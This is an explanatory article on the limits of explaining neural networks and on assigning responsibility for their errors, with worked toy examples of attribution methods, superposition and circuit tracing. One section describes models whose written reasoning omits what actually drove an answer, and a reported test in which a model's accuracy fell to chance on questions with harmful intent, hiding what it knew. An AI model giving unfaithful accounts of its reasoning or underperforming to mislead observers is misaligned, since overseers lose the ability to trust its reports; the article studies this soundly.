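# Explainability limits of neural networks and responsibility for their errors in transport, medicine and defence

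## What an explanation of a decision is, and what responsibility requires of it

A neural network is a mathematical function, fitted to examples by a training procedure, that turns a list of numbers into an output such as a score or a category. Car makers use neural networks to find pedestrians in camera images, hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans, and armed forces use them to sort what radars and drones pick up. A network may be right in the great majority of cases even though nobody, including its makers, can say why it gave a particular output. This matters most when a wrong output harms someone, because injured people, investigators and courts all ask for reasons. But they don't all ask for the same thing. "Explanation" covers several kinds of answer and "responsibility" covers several kinds of burden, so people can easily settle one question and believe they have also settled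 another.

### How a network gets its rule

The numbers that go into a network, such as a speed, a blood value or the brightness of one pixel, are its input attributes, which many papers call features. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes the calculation as a chain of layers, where the results of one layer are the inputs of the next. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the total. One common function, ReLU, written max(0, x), turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive total unchanged.

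Take an invented warning network, small enough to work by hand. It receives two sensor readings from a machine, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes a score:

s = max(0, a + b − 1) − 2 · max(0, a − b)

The network warns when s is above 0. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the first term is 0.4. The second is zero, because 0.6 − 0.8 is negative. So s = 0.4, and the network warns. Anyone who knows school algebra can work out the rule from this formula. The network warns when a + b is more than 1, unless a exceeds b by at least half the amount by which a + b exceeds 1. A network with millions of weights has a formula too, but it would fill thousands of pages, and no reader could get a rule out of it.

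A training program finds the numbers in the formula, so nobody has to write them. Engineers give it random starting weights and examples with the right answer attached, here pairs of readings labelled "warn" or "don't warn". Suppose training is nearly finished and the 2 in the formula is still a 1. The next example has a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, with the label "don't warn". The score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the network wrongly warns. The program works out which way to move each weight to shrink the error. Raising the 1 by a tenth would lower the score by 0.03, so the program raises it slightly, adjusts the other weights according to their effect on the error, and goes on to further examples. This procedure is usually called gradient descent. By the time the 1 has grown to 2, the same readings give 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and no warning.

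Nobody decided that a large lead of a over b should cancel a warning. People chose the examples, the labels, the number of layers and the measure of error, and training produced whatever rule made the errors small. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls such systems under-specified, meaning that they reach a goal without explicit instructions for reaching it. This also deprives engineers of their usual way of finding a fault, which is to check the software against a document that sets out in full what it should do. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) reports that for neural networks this document is the hardest part to supply.

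### Four answers to the question "why?"

Suppose the warning network warns at a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. The operator makes an emergency stop, the jolt injures a worker, and an inspection finds nothing wrong with the machine. Why did the network warn?

One answer is the full calculation: 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, which is above 0. This answer is exact for a network of any size, provided that someone kept the weights and the inputs, but it is almost useless to a person when the network is large. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a paper by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, points out that the law has never required anything like it. A court that asks a person for reasons does not ask for the signals in the person's neurons, and it likewise need not ask for the flow of bits through a machine.

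People usually want a summary of what mattered. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what were the main factors, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar-looking cases come out differently? In the warning network, if b is lowered by 0.3, to 0.5, the score drops to 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and the warning disappears. If a is lowered by 0.3 instead, the score is still 0.1 and the warning stays. By that test, b mattered more. Someone could find this out by trying inputs, without seeing the formula, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues think that this is often enough for legal purposes. For example, changing only an applicant's race and running the system again would show whether race changed a loan decision. They admit that this is harder when the inputs are pixels, because it is difficult to produce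 a second face that differs from the first only in gender.

A summary leaves things out by design. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed research from philosophy and psychology and found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and expect one or two causes in reply. If a program labels a picture "beetle" and someone asks why not "spider", "it has six legs" is a good answer, although having six legs is not enough to make something a beetle. For large networks, the summary is often an attribution, which gives a number for each attribute's share in the output. Whether these numbers are faithful to the network's computation is a separate problem.

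An investigator may want something else again, namely the cause of the error in the system around the network. Perhaps sensor b had drifted and reported 0.8 when the true value was 0.5. The network then did its sum correctly on a wrong number. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, offer a way to sort the possibilities. Their examples are loans and exam cheating, but the scheme fits a machine as well. A decision-maker wants to know something that nobody can observe directly, here whether the machine is about to fail. Given the true attributes x, there is some probability p(x) that it is, and the policy is to act when p(x) exceeds a chosen threshold τ. A wrong decision can then arise in three ways:

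- The recorded attributes differ from the true ones, as with the drifted sensor.
- The trained model's estimate of the probability falls on the other side of τ from the true p(x), because the model learned a poor rule.
- The readings and the estimate are both sound, and the machine simply happened to be fine. Whoever set τ accepted that this would sometimes occur.

The remedy differs from case to case: replace the sensor, retrain the network, or either accept the false alarm or move the threshold. But the full calculation, 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, is the same in every case, and so is the summary of what mattered. To tell the cases apart, somebody has to look beyond the network and test the sensor, the training data and the machine.

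The last is justification, a reason for stopping the machine on such readings that the injured worker, or a reasonable person in the worker's place, could accept. The reason might be that an emergency stop rarely hurts anyone, a failure could kill, and readings like these have often come before failures. Miller separates justification from explanation because a justification argues that a decision was good and need not describe how it came about. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) connects the two more closely, treating an explanation as part of a justification, which also includes why the outcome is right.

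Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go furthest in separating the reasons that moved a decision-maker from the reasons that make a decision right. They hold that trust requires only the latter. An American appeals judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to uncover the true motives behind them. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without a full account of how it works. They conclude that a reliable and justifiable model can be trusted without an explanation. They also describe an organ-allocation algorithm that is simple, transparent and fair, except that it marks down patients who drive a red sports car. Understanding this algorithm would lower trust in it.

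That example shows that understanding does not guarantee trust, but it also counts against their conclusion. People would learn about the sports car because the algorithm was readable. In a network with millions of weights, the same quirk could go unnoticed unless somebody thought to test for car colour. A hospital could then offer an excellent justification for a rule that its network does not follow. A justification needs at least enough of a faithful summary to show that the network follows the rule being justified.

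### What each kind of responsibility asks for

Porter and colleagues distinguish senses of responsibility using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Causal responsibility is the widest sense. Something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. By that test, the drifted sensor, the trained weights and the operator's hand on the stop button all caused the worker's injury. An explanation of causal responsibility has to identify the cause of the error in the surrounding system, but it doesn't judge anyone. Investigators worry that people will infer blame anyway, and Porter and colleagues cite guidance in which NHS England tells those who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause". They argue that causation is necessary but not sufficient for blame or liability.

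On the same account, a person deserves blame only if she was a cause of the harm, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. The duty often comes with a job. A technician who was supposed to calibrate sensor b every month, knew that it drifts, and skipped two months meets all these conditions. Porter and colleagues argue that the network cannot meet them because it has no choice about how it acts. Assigning blame therefore requires tracing the error to somebody's choice and establishing what that person could have known at the time. The summary of what mattered is relevant to this second requirement. If nobody could have told beforehand that the network's output depended so heavily on b, it is doubtful that anyone could have foreseen the harm, which is how a responsibility gap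 might open.

The amount of explanation needed to establish legal liability depends on the legal rule. Negligence, the main route to compensation in common-law countries, requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, broke it, and thereby caused harm of a kind that the duty covers. The claimant has to show where things went wrong and how the defendant's conduct compares with a reasonable person's. Criminal liability usually also requires a state of mind (intention, recklessness or knowledge), which cannot be read from a network's weights. Strict liability requires less explanation. Under American product law, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe it, a person injured through poor design can recover damages without the court considering how the maker chose the design. Discrimination cases depend on the summary of which factors mattered, because the dispute is over whether a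 forbidden factor played a part.

The duty to give an account is different in kind, since somebody may owe one without having done anything wrong. Tajouri and colleagues, drawing on a review for the European Parliament, describe accountability as an obligation to justify one's decisions, with possible sanctions if the justification is inadequate. Whoever owes the account must give a justification first of all, and enough of a summary that the person affected can dispute it. European law leaves the content rather open. Tajouri and colleagues find no definition of "explanation" in either the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, or its AI Act.

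This duty also starts earlier than the others. A doctor can usually reconstruct her reasons when a patient sues, but software, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, stores nothing about its decisions unless a designer made it do so. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) concludes that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded. If the factory kept no log of a and b, the worker will not get even the full calculation. Keeping logs can conflict with privacy rules, however, which generally favour deleting data early, as Beaudouin and colleagues observe.

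### Why average accuracy does not answer for a single case

Makers of neural networks often respond to demands for explanation with test results. Suppose engineers ran the warning network on 10,000 test cases, 50 of which were real faults. It detected 40 of the faults, missed 10 and gave 90 false alarms. It therefore made 100 errors, which is an accuracy of 99%.

The figure is the same whether the worker's injury came from a drifted sensor, a badly learned rule or bad luck. It does not show which reading triggered the warning, whether the technician did her job, or whether those readings were a good reason to stop the machine. Nor does it make this warning likely to have been right, since 90 of the network's 130 warnings were false. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that overall results can support or condemn a system, and that some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate, but they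 deny that such evidence can establish blame or innocence for a particular decision. Miller's survey reports a similar finding from psychology, that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation of one event unless it comes with a cause.

Two networks can also have the same accuracy but disagree about the case at hand. Dropping the second term of the formula gives a simpler network whose score is max(0, a + b − 1). It differs from the original only where a is well above b. If twenty of the test cases fall there, including the ten missed faults, the simpler network warns in all twenty. It gains ten correct answers and loses ten, so its accuracy is again 99%. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, it warns and the original does not. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a conflict between equally well-supported models predictive multiplicity, and count it among the grounds on which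 a decision-maker ought to reverse a decision.

Test results are relevant to whether the factory was right to install the network, and so to whether anyone deserves blame for installing it, but that is a question about a policy rather than a single decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) states that the information that justifies using a model on a whole population may be quite different from what one person needs to understand and use a decision about her. Mathematical proof is better suited to the single case, because a property proved for every input in a stated set (a verified range) holds for this input if it lies in the set. But the proof covers only what the network does with the reading 0.8, and sensor b may still have been wrong.

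## Why a decision cannot be read off a network's weights

The makers of a network can print every weight in it, so nothing about the calculation is secret. The warning network has only two units, so the printout is enough to explain its decisions. But in a large network, few units represent anything a person could name, and each unit's effect depends on the outputs of the others.

### How training stores concepts

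Suppose a camera network has to track whether a picture contains a pedestrian (x, which is 1 or 0) and whether it contains a cyclist (y, also 1 or 0). It could use one unit for each, but it could equally well use one unit that holds x + y and another that holds x − y. Later layers can still recover x exactly, as half the sum of the two units, so accuracy doesn't suffer and training doesn't discourage this arrangement. But someone who inspects the units will find no pedestrian unit, because both units mix the two concepts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of mixing is harmless in principle, since anyone who knew how the concepts had been combined could separate them without loss.

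The mixing gets worse when there are more concepts than units. Some units must then serve several concepts, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes, for the same reason that three letters can't go into two pigeonholes without sharing. Researchers call this superposition. The smallest example in the survey has two concepts and one unit. In the camera network, the unit could hold h = x − y, and the next layer could recover the pedestrian as max(0, h) and the cyclist as max(0, −h):

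- A pedestrian alone gives h = 1, which the next layer turns into "pedestrian, no cyclist".
- A cyclist alone gives h = −1, which becomes "cyclist, no pedestrian".
- An empty street gives h = 0, which becomes "neither".
- A pedestrian and a cyclist together give h = 1 − 1 = 0, which also becomes "neither".

If pedestrians and cyclists each appear in 1% of pictures, independently of each other, about one picture in 10,000 contains both. Over 10,000 pictures, the shared unit therefore makes about two errors, both on that picture, while a unit reserved for pedestrians misses the cyclist in about 100. Training favours sharing because it lowers the average error. In general, if each concept appears with probability p, Shi and colleagues put the expected error at 2p² with sharing and p without, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. However, the shared unit gives h the same value for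 a street with a pedestrian and a cyclist as for an empty one, and no later layer can distinguish the two from h alone.

Superposition also misleads people looking for a concept in a network. They usually start with a linear test, which multiplies the activations (the numbers that the units output) by suitable constants, adds the results, and measures how well the total tracks the concept. In this example, no linear test can account for more than half of the variation in x, while max(0, h) accounts for about 99% of it. A poor result on a linear test therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

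*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks but cautioned that it was very unclear how much of the result would carry over to real ones. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how many concepts from a stated list a full-sized trained network represents per dimension. They also consider it an open question whether superposition actually describes such networks or is only a useful way to think about them.

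### Why an attribute has no fixed effect

Even if every unit had a clear meaning, the layers of non-linear steps would remain. The warning network is small enough to show the problem. Its score is max(0, a + b − 1) − 2 · max(0, a − b). Raise reading a by 0.1 and the result depends on the starting point:

| Starting point | Score before | Score after | Effect of raising a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.6, b = 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | up by 0.1 |
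| a = 0.9, b = 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | down by 0.1 |
| a = 0.2, b = 0.3 | 0 | 0 | none |

How much an input matters has no single answer, because it depends on which of the network's ReLU units are on. A unit that is off outputs zero. As long as the same units stay on, the network is an ordinary weighted sum that anyone can read. Two units allow at most four patterns of on and off units. A hundred allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰, although many of those can never occur. Several attribution methods rely on gradients, which describe the network only under the pattern that holds at the input being examined.

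Worden concludes in *AI and World Models* (2026) that nobody will ever have a usable theory of a large network. Such a theory would be a catalogue of billions of weights, and getting a prediction from it would require running the network. He compares this to a calculator that looks up each product in an enormous table of unknown origin. After 120 correct answers, the user knows only that it works for those 120 questions, and the next answer may be wrong.

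It is possible to deduce general properties that hold across a set of inputs, although Worden also claims that nobody can. In the warning network, the second term is zero whenever b is at least as large as a, so the network warns for every such pair of readings whose sum exceeds 1. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, and verification software looks for proofs of the same kind in larger networks. The rest of Worden's argument depends on whether the catalogue really has no structure worth describing, which researchers who study the internal workings of networks are in effect testing.

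### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internals, researchers usually look first for the concepts a network stores and then for how these combine to produce an output. A part of the calculation that accounts for one behaviour is called a circuit. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) analysed three circuits in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. One deals with brackets, one continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text, and one works out who receives the salt in a sentence like "After Anna and Ben sat down, Ben passed the salt to". These are narrow skills in a small model, and finding circuits is itself difficult. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues criticise earlier automated methods for relying on either slow searches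 or inaccurate approximations, and offer a faster procedure.

Because single units mix concepts, researchers now mostly build circuits from other pieces. Their main tool for finding these pieces is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It converts the activations of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Each latent has a direction, and adding up the directions of the active latents should give back the original activations. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and too many active latents. A person or a language model then labels each latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

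Labels of this kind can be useful. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish two professions using text. Gender predicted the profession perfectly in the training examples, so the classifier relied on gender. Marks and colleagues traced its output in the small language model Pythia-70M to 67 latents, and a person who read them switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off 55 latents at random left it at 24.4%. In a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the gain was smaller, from 18.2% to 50.0%. A hospital would need something close to this to find a hidden rule about red sports cars, but the person reading the latents in the experiment knew the task and had an idea of what to look for.

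Other tests give less reason to think that latents match what a network has stored. Chess allows a check because the true state of the board is known. For a network trained on chess moves, the best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single latents pick out facts about the board. Linear tests that researchers had trained for each fact scored 0.98 on the same activations, so the autoencoders had missed much of the information there. In artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, two common autoencoder designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but closely matched only 3 of the directions. Another design recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the failure isn't universal, but nobody has a list of the true directions in a real network to check the results against.

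A convincing label for part of a network is also weak evidence of what that part does. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) asked people to find patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated either single units of a language model or random directions in its activation space. People found patterns in 80% of cases for the units and 82% for the random directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze part of a sparse autoencoder at its random starting values and scored how well descriptions of its latents predicted when they would be active. The partly frozen version scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90.

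Even an accurately labelled latent can be inactive on some inputs that its label covers. In Gemma-2-2B, one latent is active for words that begin with S but not for "short", because a more specific latent for that word activates instead. The penalty on active latents encourages this, since it is smaller for one active latent than for two. If a latent labelled "pedestrian" behaved the same way, its inactivity before a collision wouldn't show that the network had failed to register a pedestrian.

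### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) try to explain single outputs of a language model. They trained up to 10 million latents (30 million for a larger model) to imitate the calculations in certain layers of the model, and replaced the original units with these latents. They then ran this replacement model on one text and drew a graph of which latents had influenced which others, from the words of the text to the output. Such an attribution graph is a local explanation, because it explains one output for one input, but it is built from the model's internal calculations.

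In one example, the model had to complete an acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after being given the N. The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through latents for saying the first letter of each word, and meet in latents for saying "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts by directing the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on. Their method holds attention fixed at its values for that text, so the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved.

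The replacement model is also an imperfect copy. To make it match the original exactly on the chosen text, the researchers add the difference back in as "error nodes", whose contents nobody has interpreted. This match doesn't guarantee that the two models work alike, so Ameisen and colleagues also changed individual latents and checked whether the original model responded as the graph predicted. It mostly did. They prune the graph to make it easier for people to read. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained, but the result may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

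The table shows how much these methods account for. The figure for matching words is from Ameisen and colleagues. The others are from the survey by Shi and colleagues, who collected them from several teams.

| What the figure measures | Model | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations of a middle layer | Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | at least 65% |
| The same for another model, extrapolated to an unlimited number of latents | Gemma 2 9B (2025) | about 81% |
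| Influence along paths through the graph that avoid error nodes | 18-layer test model (2025) | 61% |
| Texts on which the replacement model, without error nodes, predicts the same next word | 18-layer test model (2025) | 50% |
| Texts for which the graph gave its makers a satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | about a quarter |

These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The last is the researchers' own judgment of their work. The 50% comes from a set of texts chosen to be difficult, on which the original model was correct but with only modest confidence.

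An explanation that covers a high percentage of a layer can still miss the important part. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split the activations that represent a concept into two parts, one of which held 6 to 7% of the variation. Swapping that small part for the corresponding part of another concept brought the other concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the larger part. Shi and colleagues found no replication of this result, but it shows how the unexplained third of a layer could be irrelevant to a decision or could contain what determined it.

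Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models whose weights are public, and describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps. A joint report on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. But anyone who relied on such a graph to say what would have happened otherwise would often be wrong. Shi and colleagues report a preliminary test from May 2026 in which a language model had to pick out which of several similar-looking latents would push an output in a given direction. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 when it had only the texts that activated each latent, and 0.355 when it also had the latent's connections and the words it promoted.

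### How far this reaches into cameras, scanners and controllers

Nearly all of these figures are for language models. Ameisen and colleagues credit earlier researchers with finding circuits in vision networks, made up of units that seem to represent meaningful concepts. Shi and colleagues listed the work on superposition and recovered concepts outside language. Their list includes image generators, models of cells and fluids, and a forecasting network, but no network that drives a vehicle, flies an aircraft or controls a machine.

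Attempts to match parts of a network to human concepts have had mixed results. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2026) tried to change one clinical concept at a time in three networks that process recordings of brain activity. They could change some concepts selectively, but not age and disease, because altering either disturbed the other. A neurologist therefore could not use this method to tell whether a network had flagged a recording because of disease or because of the patient's age. In models of single cells, 29% to 59% of the latents matched entries in biological databases. But when researchers compared the latents with the effects of reducing gene activity, only 3 of 48 gene regulators produced the specific response expected from the labels.

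Superposition may also matter less in some of these networks. A single-author preprint on a network that forecasts time series, the kind of data many sensors produce, found that a larger set of latents changed performance by only 0.214% on average, and concluded that this network doesn't need superposition. That would make the network easier to read, but changing the most active latents also barely moved the forecast, so the latents didn't explain much. An accident investigator can't assume that a result from a language model, good or bad, holds for a braking controller until someone repeats the tests on it.

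### A model's own account of its reasoning

Anyone can ask a language model for its reasons, and many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. But the same process produces both the reasons and the answer, and ordinary training rewards text that is plausible or leads to a correct answer. A model can therefore reach the right answer for reasons quite different from the ones it gives. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites five papers from 2023 to 2025 for the conclusion that the written steps need not reflect the computation.

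To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, a researcher can plant a cue. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question, then switches to B when the researcher repeats the question and adds that a senior colleague favours B. Since nothing else has changed, the remark caused the switch. If the written reasoning supports B on medical grounds and never mentions the colleague, it omits that cause. Another test is to delete or corrupt some of the written steps and have the model finish from there. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on those steps. Both tests can expose unfaithful reasoning, but they can't rule it out, because the researcher tries only the cues and changes she thinks of.

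Outward behaviour can also mislead when a model gives no reasons. The survey by Shi and colleagues describes an experiment from November 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a harmful intention to the questions, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. Suppressing a single latent associated with refusal brought accuracy back to 93%, so an observer who concluded from the drop that the model didn't know the answers would have been misled. The researchers had to intervene inside the model to find this out, and they didn't check widely what else the intervention changed.

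Most of the networks in cars, scanners and radars output scores, positions or categories rather than text, so they produce no stated reasons for their decisions. If a manufacturer added a language model to describe what such a network had done, the description would come from a different network, and separate evidence would be needed to show that it accurately reflected how the first network had worked.

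### Building models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain black boxes and use models that are readable from the start, such as short lists of rules or scores that a person can add up by hand. An explanation that agreed with a network on every input would amount to the network itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. The person affected by a decision can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in their case. Rudin also argued that readable models can be just as accurate, at least when the data are meaningful quantities in a table, such as age, blood pressure and previous illnesses.

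Her argument is hard to rebut when the data are in tables. If a short list of rules does as well as a network, a hospital that chooses the network gives up the explanation for no benefit. Images and sensor signals are different, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself. A rule about the brightness of pixel 40,312 is as unreadable as a weight, and a rule about wheels or faces requires a system that can first detect them. Defenders of ordinary networks reply that restricting a model to such named concepts reduces accuracy, because a fixed list will leave out some of the useful information in the picture.

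The concept bottleneck model, introduced in 2020, is the usual compromise. One part of the network estimates how far each named concept is present, and a simple final step adds up the concepts' contributions. For example, a score of 2.0 for "cyclist" might be the exact sum of 0.9 for "wheels", 0.7 for "upright figure", 0.3 for unnamed concepts that the network formed itself, and a remainder of 0.1. The unnamed concepts are meant to cover what the named ones miss, which recovers accuracy but makes the score less readable.

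The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reported that training networks with one concept per unit had proved hard and might be impractical until far more computing power was available. Madsen and colleagues at the developer Guide Labs have since tried a version of the bottleneck on Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They compiled a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, automatically labelled over a trillion words and word fragments with them, and trained the model to route its predictions through the concepts.

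Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and report that the layer reduces performance by only a small, fixed amount as models grow. This trend may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the concept layer made up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters and held back its performance. They acknowledge that this makes the improvement with scale look steeper.

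The concept layer accounts for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a predicted word's score. This includes unnamed concepts, so the share that a person could read is lower. A language model rated how well the words promoted by the named concepts fit their labels, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. A label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's contribution to the sum would then be correct, but its label would hide a forbidden factor.

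Steerling-8B's developers don't claim that the whole model is understandable, because the concept layer holds only about 4% of the parameters. The other 96% belong to an otherwise opaque network that determines which concepts are present. The model handles only text, so it doesn't settle the dispute about images and sensors, where someone would first have to label enormous numbers of recordings with concepts that matter for driving or diagnosis. If a car had such a network and its log contained the entry "pedestrian: absent" just before a collision, an investigator would know where in the calculation the error lay, but the step from the camera image to that entry would be as hard to read as before.

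## What explanations computed after the fact can and cannot show

To explain a single decision, engineers usually run a separate program that feeds inputs to the finished network, or computes its gradients, and turns the results into a local explanation. These post-hoc methods require no change to the network, and some work without access to its weights. The warning network is a good test case for them because anyone can check the results against its formula.

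### How the methods arrive at their numbers

The simplest explanation is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes when one attribute rises slightly. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the second unit of the warning network is off, so the score is a + b − 1 = 0.4 and the gradient is (1, 1). Someone might use this gradient to predict the score at a = 1.0 and b = 0.6, where a is 0.4 higher and b is 0.2 lower. The prediction is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6, a stronger warning than before. But the second unit is on at the new readings, so the true score is 0.6 − 2 · 0.4 = −0.2 and the warning disappears. The gradient was correct at the original readings, but it did not include the effect of a unit that was off there.

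LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) runs the model on many inputs near the one being explained and fits a weighted sum to the scores. The fitted weights are the explanation. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, drew 100 such inputs at random for each explanation, but four are enough here. Moving each reading up or down by 0.05 gives best-fitting weights of 1 and 1, the same as the gradient. Moving each up or down by 0.2 gives scores of 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.8, and the weights become 0.5 for a and 1.5 for b. Only one of the four inputs has a above b, but it makes b look three times as important as a.

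The next two methods compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for "nothing unusual". Suppose a quiet machine gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.2, where the score is 0. Integrated gradients follow the straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, average the gradient along the way, and multiply by the distance that each attribute has moved:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

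For the first 60% of the line, a + b is below 1 and the gradient is zero. For the remaining 40%, the gradient is (1, 1). Reading a changed by 0.4, so its share is 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16. Reading b changed by 0.6, so its share is 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24. The shares add up to 0.4, the difference between the score and the baseline score.

SHAP divides up the same difference by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which splits a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the average score when the attributes in the set S keep their actual values and all others take values from background data. With n attributes, the share of attribute j is

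φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. In other words, the attributes join one at a time, and φⱼ is what j adds on joining, averaged over all possible orders. With the quiet machine as the only background record, the four scores are:

- 0 with neither actual reading (a = 0.2, b = 0.2)
- −0.8 with the actual a only (a = 0.6, b = 0.2)
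- 0 with the actual b only (a = 0.2, b = 0.8)
- 0.4 with both (a = 0.6, b = 0.8)

Reading a therefore gets a share of ½(−0.8 − 0) + ½(0.4 − 0) = −0.2, and reading b gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(0.4 + 0.8) = 0.6. The shares again add up to 0.4.

| Method | Reading a | Reading b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, steps of 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, steps of 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0.2, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.24 |
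| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| SHAP, baseline (0.2, 0.2) | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Every row is calculated correctly for the same warning. The first three rows give rates of change and the last three give shares of a difference, so their sizes aren't comparable, but people who read attributions mostly look at signs and order. Even with the same baseline, integrated gradients and SHAP give opposite signs for reading *a*, and so opposite answers about whether it counted towards the warning. If the baseline is the most alarming state, (1, 1), both readings count against the warning, because both are lower than in that state.

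A counterfactual explanation gives a different input instead of a list of numbers. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines one version as the smallest change to a single attribute that alters the decision. For the warning network, this means lowering reading b by about 0.27, to 0.53. If both readings may change, raising a by 0.08 and lowering b by 0.24 is enough, which is a smaller change overall. Finding the smallest change to both readings also shows that no closer input gets a different decision, and Günther and colleagues call the result a strong counterfactual. But they note that practical software only searches for some nearby input with a different decision, which they call a weak counterfactual. The pair a = 1.0 and b = 0.6 would qualify, but it doesn't show whether a much smaller change would also have cancelled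 the warning.

### Disagreement on real networks

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) applied four of these methods to a network's classification of one patient as diabetic. The gradient ranked a score for family history of diabetes first. SHAP ranked glucose first and counted body mass index against the diagnosis, while LIME and integrated gradients counted it in favour. LIME also gave insulin a large negative share, and integrated gradients gave one to blood pressure. If a doctor wanted to tell this patient whether her weight had contributed to the result, the answer would depend on which method the doctor used.

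Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The survey traces much of the disagreement to choices that users seldom see, such as the baseline, the path from it, the way of perturbing inputs, and the definition of an absent attribute. Some of the disagreement may also come from biases in the methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests whether six methods applied to text classifiers systematically favour certain words or positions in the text.

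An explanation can even be independent of the network. A program that always highlights the largest input value, or the most prominent object in a picture, may produce something plausible without using the network's weights. Researchers can test for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and computing the explanation again. If it hardly changes, it can't have come from anything the network learned. Visual inspection can't replace this test because, as Rawal and colleagues point out, people often rate an image explanation as good when it marks the right region, whether or not the network used that region.

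### What one attribution can establish

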